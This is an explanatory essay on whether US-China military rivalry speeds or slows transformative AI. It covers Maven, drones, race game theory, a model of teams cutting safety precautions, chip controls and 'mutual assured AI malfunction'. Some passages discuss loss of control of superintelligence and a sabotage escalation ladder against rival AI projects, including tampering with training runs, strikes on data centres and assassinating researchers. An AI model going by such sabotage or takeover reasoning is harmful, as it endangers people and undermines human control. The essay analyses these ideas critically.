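# Does military rivalry between the United States and China speed or slow the development of transformative AI?

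## Military AI, frontier AI and what "faster" means

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each plans for a possible war with the other. Both are putting AI into their armed forces, while companies in both countries compete to build more capable general-purpose systems. Many people who study the rivalry expect it to bring far more powerful AI sooner, others expect it to cause delay, and some think it hardly matters. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "military AI", "race" and "faster" to mean different things.

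### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI means AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies use, for purposes such as drone guidance, targeting, planning, cyber operations and logistics. A prominent American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data from many military systems so that commanders can select targets much faster. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Stanley didn't estimate how many targets the same forces would have struck without Maven, so the number is better evidence of how widely the military uses it than of how much it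 helps.

In the war in Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer themselves to the target, as McAuliffe explains in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Ukrainian firms sell the equipment as small modules that hold a compact chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington.

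Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough onboard computing to run perception and decision-making software. Bondar attributes this to narrow machine-learning functions that Russian developers embed in drones and battlefield software, not to a breakthrough in advanced AI. Weapons can evidently become much more autonomous without any improvement in the world's most capable models.

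Much military AI is used for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, an internal platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It now offers versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The ChatGPT version supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms.

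### Frontier models and what may come after them

Frontier models, such as those behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Unlike a drone's guidance module, a single frontier model can write software, work through mathematics and draft a logistics plan. Training one takes compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) on the scale of whole data centres.

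Most of the argument about rivalry concerns systems more powerful than these. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first term is defined by effects and the other two by ability, so transformative AI need not arrive at the same time as AGI or superintelligence. A system short of AGI might transform the economy by automating enough research and production, and an AGI might not transform it for years if its owners kept the system inside the laboratory.

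Definitions of AGI vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define the term, and most of the definitions include human-level performance or better on valuable tasks, across a general range, with some autonomy. That is a lower bar than matching the most capable people. Politicians use such terms even more loosely. President Trump ordered a rebrand that renamed the Pentagon's AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026), but the new name is not evidence that the office has a superintelligence.

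### How the two connect

Drone guidance systems and frontier models differ in size and purpose, but they depend on the same industry. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. Russian developers also adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for military use. They have used Llama and Mistral from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from Chinese ones.

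Some engineers also work on both military and civilian AI. Bondar found that Russia integrates AI most successfully in firms that sell to both civilian and military customers, because those firms have more data and can test and retrain their systems more often than closed military programmes.

The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models inside its classified systems. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it replaced Claude in Maven with other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military applications of AI are often functionally identical.

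The need to protect classified data limits the military's use of commercial AI infrastructure. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and that secure compute is one of its biggest constraints. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres under the name "AI Arsenal".

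In nearly all these cases the technology moves from the civilian market to the armed forces. For military rivalry to speed up frontier AI, something has to move the other way, such as money, compute, skilled people or political permission to build. The main question is whether that happens, and how much.

Whether military rivalry speeds or slows transformative AI depends partly on what governments think they are racing for. An arms race is a contest in which each side builds up military strength because the other does, so two countries that both buy AI for their own reasons are not in an arms race. There is also more than one contest to consider. In their edited volume, Kreps and colleagues point to an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate AI races between the United States and China.

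A state that wants better drones has little reason to push for superintelligence, but it has a strong reason if it accepts the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). On that doctrine, AI systems eventually take over AI research, so even a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up, and the leader can then use its lead to build weapons that neutralise every opponent cheaply. The doctrine also assumes that people can keep control of such a system. Those who expect to lose control see nothing to gain from winning the race, and those who expect AI to replace much human work without upsetting the military balance see only ordinary economic gains.

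### The two countries in December 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. The leading Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, trail by some months, though the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single capability index, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on cybersecurity tasks. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nonetheless found Chinese models already in wide use in the American market. All these comparisons cover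 only public models. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

### Three speeds

When people say that rivalry makes AI go "faster", they may mean any of three things.

Frontier speed is how fast the most capable models improve. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that technique have gained 6 points a year. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5. The index only approximates frontier speed, because outsiders can't test models that companies keep private.

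Adoption speed is how fast armed forces and the wider economy put AI to use. It can be high in one respect and low in another. Maven's users doubled in under nine months, yet one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplishes what takes four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but even if the true difference is much smaller than twelvefold, it would probably still be large. Armed forces could become much more capable for several years just by catching up with products already on sale.

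Visible speed is how fast the public sees progress. It depends on what developers and governments choose to publish, and therefore on the disclosure lag, which is the time between when a capability first exists and when the public learns of it.

Rivalry can speed up one of these while slowing others. Suppose a company, left alone, would finish a model able to do most scientific research in early 2029 and release it two months later. The US government, afraid that China will steal the model, moves the project to a guarded site and doubles its compute. The company finishes in mid-2028, but the government keeps the result secret until 2030. Frontier speed has risen, but visible speed has fallen, and someone following the news in the summer of 2029 would reasonably think that AI had stalled. Civilian adoption has also slowed, because the model reaches the civilian economy almost a year later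 than it otherwise would have.

Transformative AI is defined by changes to the economy and society, so it needs both a capable enough model and wide enough use. Visible speed affects its arrival only indirectly, by influencing what investors, voters and rival governments believe.

### The counterfactual question

Whether military rivalry between the United States and China speeds or slows the development of transformative AI depends on how two dates compare. *R* is the date transformative AI arrives in the actual world. *N* is the date it would arrive in a world with the same science, companies and commercial competition, but in which neither state prepared to fight the other. If *N* is later than *R*, rivalry brings transformative AI forward by *N* − *R*. If *N* is earlier, rivalry delays it.

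Without the rivalry, some military AI budgets and much of the fear of falling behind would disappear, but so would much of the secrecy and most chip controls (government limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to another country). The answer is therefore a net effect, which could be small even if the rivalry greatly speeds development in some ways and greatly slows it in others. It also depends on when the rivalry is imagined to end, because a world without it since 2015 would have a different chip industry by now, while a world in which it ended tomorrow would start with today's.

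Observation cannot settle this, because nobody will ever observe *N*, and *R* is still in the future. We also have no control group, which would have to be a second pair of superpowers with the same technology but no rivalry. Periods when rivalry and AI progress both increased are not much help, because other causes are always at work. For example, the faster progress of the reasoning models of September 2024 has an obvious technical source, and we can't tell from the index whether fear of China helped bring in funding for the research.

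In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) argue that claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. They compared how officials and internet users in both countries discussed R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips made for China, with specifications reduced to meet American export rules. American officials took R1 as a sign that the export controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder go too far when they deny that the race is a fact at all, since money that a government spends out of mistaken fear still buys chips. But their account is a good reason not to treat a speech about beating China, or even a budget that follows it, as evidence that the money would not have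 been spent anyway.

The remaining task is to estimate separately how much money and compute rivalry adds, how much it withholds, and how it affects the exchange of ideas, and to compare each effect with what companies would do anyway. There are three broad, conflicting views of the result.

One view is that rivalry speeds AI up, because each government fears the other's lead and so spends more and restrains its companies less. This would be an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A second view is that rivalry slows AI down, because chip controls, sabotage, secrecy and public opposition keep hardware, ideas and people away from those who could use them. A third view is that commercial competition determines the pace, and that companies would build transformative AI at about the same time whatever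 the armed forces did.

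## The case that rivalry with China speeds AI development

Some people want the United States to race China to superintelligence, and others think such a race could end in catastrophe. Both groups believe racing would bring powerful AI sooner, but they disagree about whether the speed is worth the danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the United States must treat AI as a matter of national survival because whoever first controls superintelligence will completely dominate everyone else, and China has a realistic chance of being first.

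The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) in November 2024. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition comes close to superintelligence. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Axios, in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.

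The critics accept many of the same premises. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that this advantage makes a race self-defeating, because a race invites an attack by the rival, loss of control over the AI, and an extreme concentration of power at home. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reach similar conclusions, though they share two authors and so are not independent of each other. Both deny that the United States and China are clearly in such a race already, but argue that if the two governments do race, AI will come faster and less safely.

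According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state in an AI race has two priorities: to avoid slowing its own frontier AI development and to slow its rival's. Only the first supports the case that rivalry speeds up AI development.

### The security dilemma

If the United States built a large military data centre purely because officials feared Chinese cyberattacks, Chinese officials could see the building and its power lines but not the intentions behind them. Chips used for cyber defence can also be used to train a frontier model or plan an attack, so Chinese officials would have to allow for the worst and build a data centre too. American officials would then take the Chinese data centre as confirmation of their fears.

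AI is harder to judge from outside than earlier weapons were. Analysts could count missiles and bombers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI in that way, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may believe it is falling behind.

Public statements add to the fear. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2024 called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner would have to take this seriously without knowing whether the US government agreed. On the American side, Aschenbrenner recommends planning for an all-out Chinese AGI effort, though he says China has yet to wake up to AGI. If Washington prepares for a Chinese effort that does not exist, it gives Beijing a reason to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum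 warn that belief in a race could become self-fulfilling in this way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs understate the dangers of racing and overstate the benefit of winning, so they lower the payoff for racing together to 1 and the payoff for racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their revised numbers, a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races, so any chance that the rival will race is a reason to race. Their case against racing therefore needs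 a further argument that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman assign a much higher value to mutual restraint. In their version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that is sure its rival will hold back now does better by holding back too. If it is unsure, and *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, its expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so racing is better when *p* is below 1/9, or about 11%. The payoffs are only illustrative, and a government that feared defeat more and runaway AI less would race even at higher values of *p*. Distrust alone can therefore lead two governments to race when both would prefer slow development.

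### Belief in a decisive lead

Distrust creates pressure for speed if officials also believe that being first decides the outcome. Without that belief, it might only produce larger arsenals. Aschenbrenner argues that being first would be decisive because, once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, billions of copies could invent weapons day and night, and a century of military progress might take less than a decade. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would then matter as much as a lead of decades in ordinary weapons.

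Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is speculation about machines nobody has built. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

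Aschenbrenner also has to show that China could overtake the United States, since a leader with no serious competitor has no need to hurry. The chapter describes two ways this could happen. China could outbuild the United States, because it can make adequate but expensive AI chips and has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories.

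Whether officials believe this argument matters more for the speed of AI development than whether it is right. An official who accepts the "dominance doctrine" will think that every month spent on permits or safety tests helps the enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive advantage, national security depends on who has that advantage, and some rival is racing or is likely to. A government that rejects any one of them has much less reason to hurry. Supporters of racing also hope that AGI will cure diseases and raise economic growth, but they would have those hopes even without China, so any resulting speedup is not an effect of the rivalry.

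### What Washington ordered in 2026

American policy has moved in the direction the Commission recommended, though not as far. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It followed an executive order on AI innovation and security, according to Miller (2026) in *The White House Takes Bold Steps to Strengthen National Security Through AI*.

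In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump complained that bureaucracy had held back American adoption of AI while competitors kept fielding it for military and intelligence purposes. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

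Most of the orders concern adoption. Trump gave agencies 120 days to change their procurement rules so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Adopting existing models speeds up the development of new ones only if agencies' payments, or the prospect of them, lead companies to build more than they had planned.

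Two other orders could speed up frontier AI development more directly. Officials had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities for next-generation AI. Several agencies must also form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint research that the companies could not do alone. But the facilities depend on money from Congress, and some of the memorandum's other provisions could slow development. Agencies must use special pay to hire technical AI talent, and some of those people would otherwise be improving frontier models. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

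The public text mentions neither China nor AGI, though it may not be the whole policy, because Trump also ordered a classified annex. The published orders fall well short of a Manhattan Project. A government would have some reason to fix slow procurement even without a rival, so the reference to competitors does not prove that the rivalry caused the orders.

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A task force does not by itself add compute or researchers to frontier development, though the name suggests a race to superintelligence.

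Chinese analysts follow these moves. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of the memorandum that discusses, among other things, Washington's wish to stop AI suppliers from interrupting military services. Such attention is necessary for a security dilemma, but it is not evidence that Beijing has responded.

### Learning from other people's wars

Armed forces also learn from wars in which the United States and China do not fight each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that such wars are likely to accelerate military competition in AI, because fighting shows which systems work and that knowledge spreads. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange it.

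The war in Ukraine shows how conflict can speed development. When jamming defeats a drone, its maker finds out quickly and has a customer who needs a better version at once. A peacetime programme has neither advantage. The war with Iran may also have sped up American use of Maven, although the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI anyway.

Methods can spread quickly even to groups with few resources. Kempkey and colleagues note that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from conflict zones to such groups so far. They also warn that they judge only the direction of an effect, not its size.

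Battlefield learning mostly improves narrow systems such as drone guidance and speeds up their adoption. It could also affect frontier models indirectly, since officials who have watched AI help to win a battle will more readily believe that superior AI could win a war. But the wars in Ukraine and Iran might well have happened without the US-China rivalry, so the rivalry's contribution is only the extra effort that the two governments put into learning from those wars because they fear each other.

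### Pressure to skip safety work

Rivalry could bring AI sooner without extra money, because a developer can finish earlier by doing less testing and less research on whether a model will do what its owners want. Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might allow this. In their example, American officials think there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence they build would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. Without a rival, the same 10% would be a strong reason to wait.

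Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume, for simplicity rather than as an estimate, that racing doubles the pace of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaced it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

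The model represents rivalry as "enmity", or *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Another variable, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are so close in capability that cutting precautions largely decides who wins.

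In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54, despite the added risk. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its level. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose complete safety.

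If enmity is 0.5, neither team gains by being the first to reduce safety. A team that loses to a safe rival still gets 0.5, so each team's expected payoff is 0.75 when both are completely safe. If one team lowered its safety level to 0.9, its expected payoff would fall to about 0.74. Both teams therefore keep all their precautions, and there is no disaster.

The general rule for two teams comes from comparing the benefit and harm of a very small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. It also adds a disaster risk of ε in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The benefit and harm are equal when *se*/µ = 1/2, which gives *s* = µ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

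Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Both races are more dangerous when teams know about their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This counts against the White House's instruction in NSPM-11 that intelligence agencies give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technology. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

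More competitors usually add to the danger too. With µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80%. A contest between two countries that each have several leading companies may therefore be riskier than the two-team case suggests.

The model predicts how much risk the teams take, but not how soon they finish. Their scores determine only who finishes first. No team can buy more capability, so the model leaves out the spending through which governments might speed AI up. It implies something about speed only if precautions take time, or use people and compute that would otherwise make the AI more capable. In the two-team case without knowledge, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.5. If complete safety took 12 months longer than no safety, the winner would then finish six months earlier. The 12-month figure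 is invented, and the true one could be much smaller or larger.

The assumption is plausible for a long review before release. It is less plausible for work that makes a model dependable, because customers want that work too. The White House told agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A company that skipped all such work might finish its model sooner but produce one that the armed forces could not use.

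### Whether a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring the advantage racers expect. If AI improves fairly continuously, having the newest model may not be enough to dominate a rival that has the previous one. The leader might need a much larger lead, for example being at the thirtieth level of capability while its rival is at the fifteenth.

Such a gap would be hard to open. If extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level would withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state.

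Katzke and Futerman add that if transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, its first developer might not gain a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up by developing and adopting it themselves. An argument for racing to superintelligence therefore does not necessarily justify racing to transformative AI.

Supporters of racing can reply that the gap might open suddenly, in an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a fast process would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

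Their doubts are a stronger argument against racing as a policy than against the claim that rivalry speeds up AI development. A government that wrongly expects a decisive lead will still build data centres. If rivals keep closing the gap, a leader who wants to stay ahead may have to move faster. The doubts would slow development only if officials came to share them, because officials who expected China to copy every result within months would have less reason to pay for the research.

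### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead in the race could use part of it to slow down before the end, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its compute to safety research. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would have no margin. On this plan, rivalry first speeds AI up and then allows a delay at the most dangerous moment. If the race had brought superintelligence forward by a year, a six-month pause would undo half of that speedup.

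In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, but greater enmity makes it less careful. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and only 0.2 if enmity is 1. The formula applies only if the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, which real governments do not.

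Rendall and colleagues think the plan relies on too much going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and the US government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that in an administration that speaks of global AI dominance. Katzke and Futerman argue that a Chinese government that understood the stakes would be least likely to attack an American project if it thought it could still win the race, but that a race that close leaves no time for safety.

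The current American lead also looks much closer to two months than to two years. Epoch AI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months, which is a rough guide to China's lag. If the gap between unreleased models is similar, a six-month American pause would leave China two months ahead. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a government with a lead that small would almost certainly keep racing.

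## The case that rivalry slows AI development

Each state in an AI race tries to slow its rival as well as speed itself up. If both slow each other enough, the rivalry could delay transformative AI. Few people argue for this view as a whole. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues), which assumes that only the other side will be delayed. Military analysts who write about attacks on data centres mostly worry about war rather than the pace of AI progress.

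Rivalry could slow AI development in several separate ways. Rivals deny each other chips, people and research. Military work uses up scarce engineers and compute. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and each state may threaten to sabotage the other's most advanced projects.

How much a setback delays the first transformative AI depends largely on which country it affects. Suppose an American company would build the first one in January and a Chinese company would follow in May. Delaying only the American company by a year would push the date back just four months, because the Chinese company would then finish first, and delaying only the Chinese company would not change the date at all. The date would move by a full year only if both companies were delayed that long. In practice, a delay in one country can also slow the other. Chinese developers can train on the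 outputs of American models, so a setback to American companies slows them too, and an American company with no close competitor might work more slowly.

### Denying chips, people and research

The United States already denies China advanced hardware through chip controls, but these target the country that is behind in AI. Even if the controls work well, they can delay the first transformative AI only indirectly, for example by making American companies feel safer. In the long run they could speed it up, if China responds by building a larger chip industry than it otherwise would have.

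Limits on the movement of people and the sharing of research are more likely to slow both countries. If the United States refuses a visa to a Chinese engineer, an American laboratory loses the engineer, though a Chinese one may hire them. If Chinese developers stop releasing open-weight models, American companies lose models and techniques that they now get free, and the Chinese developers lose the improvements that outsiders make. These effects are predictions, and nobody can measure their size from the record of AI progress, because companies also restrict what they publish for commercial reasons.

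### Engineers and compute for the armed forces

Military work, such as improving targeting systems, takes engineers' time away from frontier models. Armed forces are already competing for these engineers, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum told agencies to use special pay to hire technical AI talent. Armed forces are also competing for chips. The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it needs its own facilities, and frontier companies cannot use the chips in them.

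How much military demand delays frontier models depends on how much compute it takes from their developers. Suppose the compute available to frontier developers doubles every year. If classified systems took 2% of it, the developers would fall about 11 days behind where they would have been, and if classified systems took 20%, almost four months. These shares are invented, but at that growth rate the armed forces would need to take a large part of the supply to cause a long delay.

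Weapons that use narrow AI probably take very little compute away from frontier developers. The Russian drones that Bondar examined ran mostly on ordinary commercial electronics, not data-centre chips. Drone makers compete with frontier developers for engineers more than for compute. Running classified versions of frontier models competes more directly with frontier development for compute, because both use the same kind of chip.

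The argument from diversion also depends on a fixed supply of chips and engineers. That supply is nearly fixed for a year or two, because chip factories take years to build and engineers take years to train. Over a longer period, military orders could increase the supply by paying for more factories and attracting more students. Diversion slows whichever country does it, but diversion in the United States is more likely than diversion in China to delay the first transformative AI, because American companies lead. Competition for staff and secure compute is visible today, but any resulting delay at the frontier is still a prediction.

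### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or invasion could stop chip shipments. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a powerful state could interrupt deliveries of the most advanced AI chips for months, or even years, because so few suppliers can make them.

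Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers could keep improving their algorithms, but the stock of compute would stop growing. If new supply stopped for 18 months and growth then resumed at the old rate, every later level of compute would arrive 18 months late. The delay would be longer if the fighting destroyed chip factories. AI itself would be delayed less than compute, since better algorithms would make up for some of the missing chips.

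A cut-off alone would hurt the United States most, because American companies depend heavily on TSMC, while export controls have already pushed Chinese companies towards chips made at home. It could shrink or even reverse the American lead. A war would probably slow both countries. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that in a war over Taiwan, either power might attack the other's AI sector to coerce its rival or weaken the rival's economy, even if AI had not caused the war.

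These are all predictions. The rivalry also would not cause the whole delay, because China might attack Taiwan even if the United States had no plans to defend it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes the most detailed argument that rivalry slows AI development. Under what the paper calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. The rivals have a reason to act early because they face domination if the project succeeds and the state keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if the state loses control.

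The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project that has not yet hurt anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, break the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) into three premises: superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The conclusion is that both countries will accept slower development. If any premise is false, the conclusion does not follow. Because the slowdown is mutual, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum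 do not count MAIM as racing.

The threat would grow in steps, starting with each state spying on the other's laboratories to learn how far they had progressed. It might then secretly interfere with a training run so that the model turned out worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

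*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, describes steps China might take as it escalates against the United States. Before firing a missile, China might hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, or assassinate leading researchers. After conventional missiles, it could use nuclear ones, including explosions high in the atmosphere whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics across much of the United States. Escalating gradually gives the other government a chance to see how serious the threat is and back down.

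In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses deterrence theory to derive seven conditions that such a threat must meet. MIRI, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the work as his own view, not the institute's. There must be a red line that nobody can avoid crossing on the way to the dangerous system. Rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and they must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The damage they threaten must outweigh what the other state hopes to gain, and that state's leaders must be responsive to losses and gains.

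### Seeing the danger in time

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". Abecassis thinks this is far too late. By then, getting from permitted work, such as AI that writes software, to a decisive weapon might take very little time, and the rival would have to notice and respond within that time.

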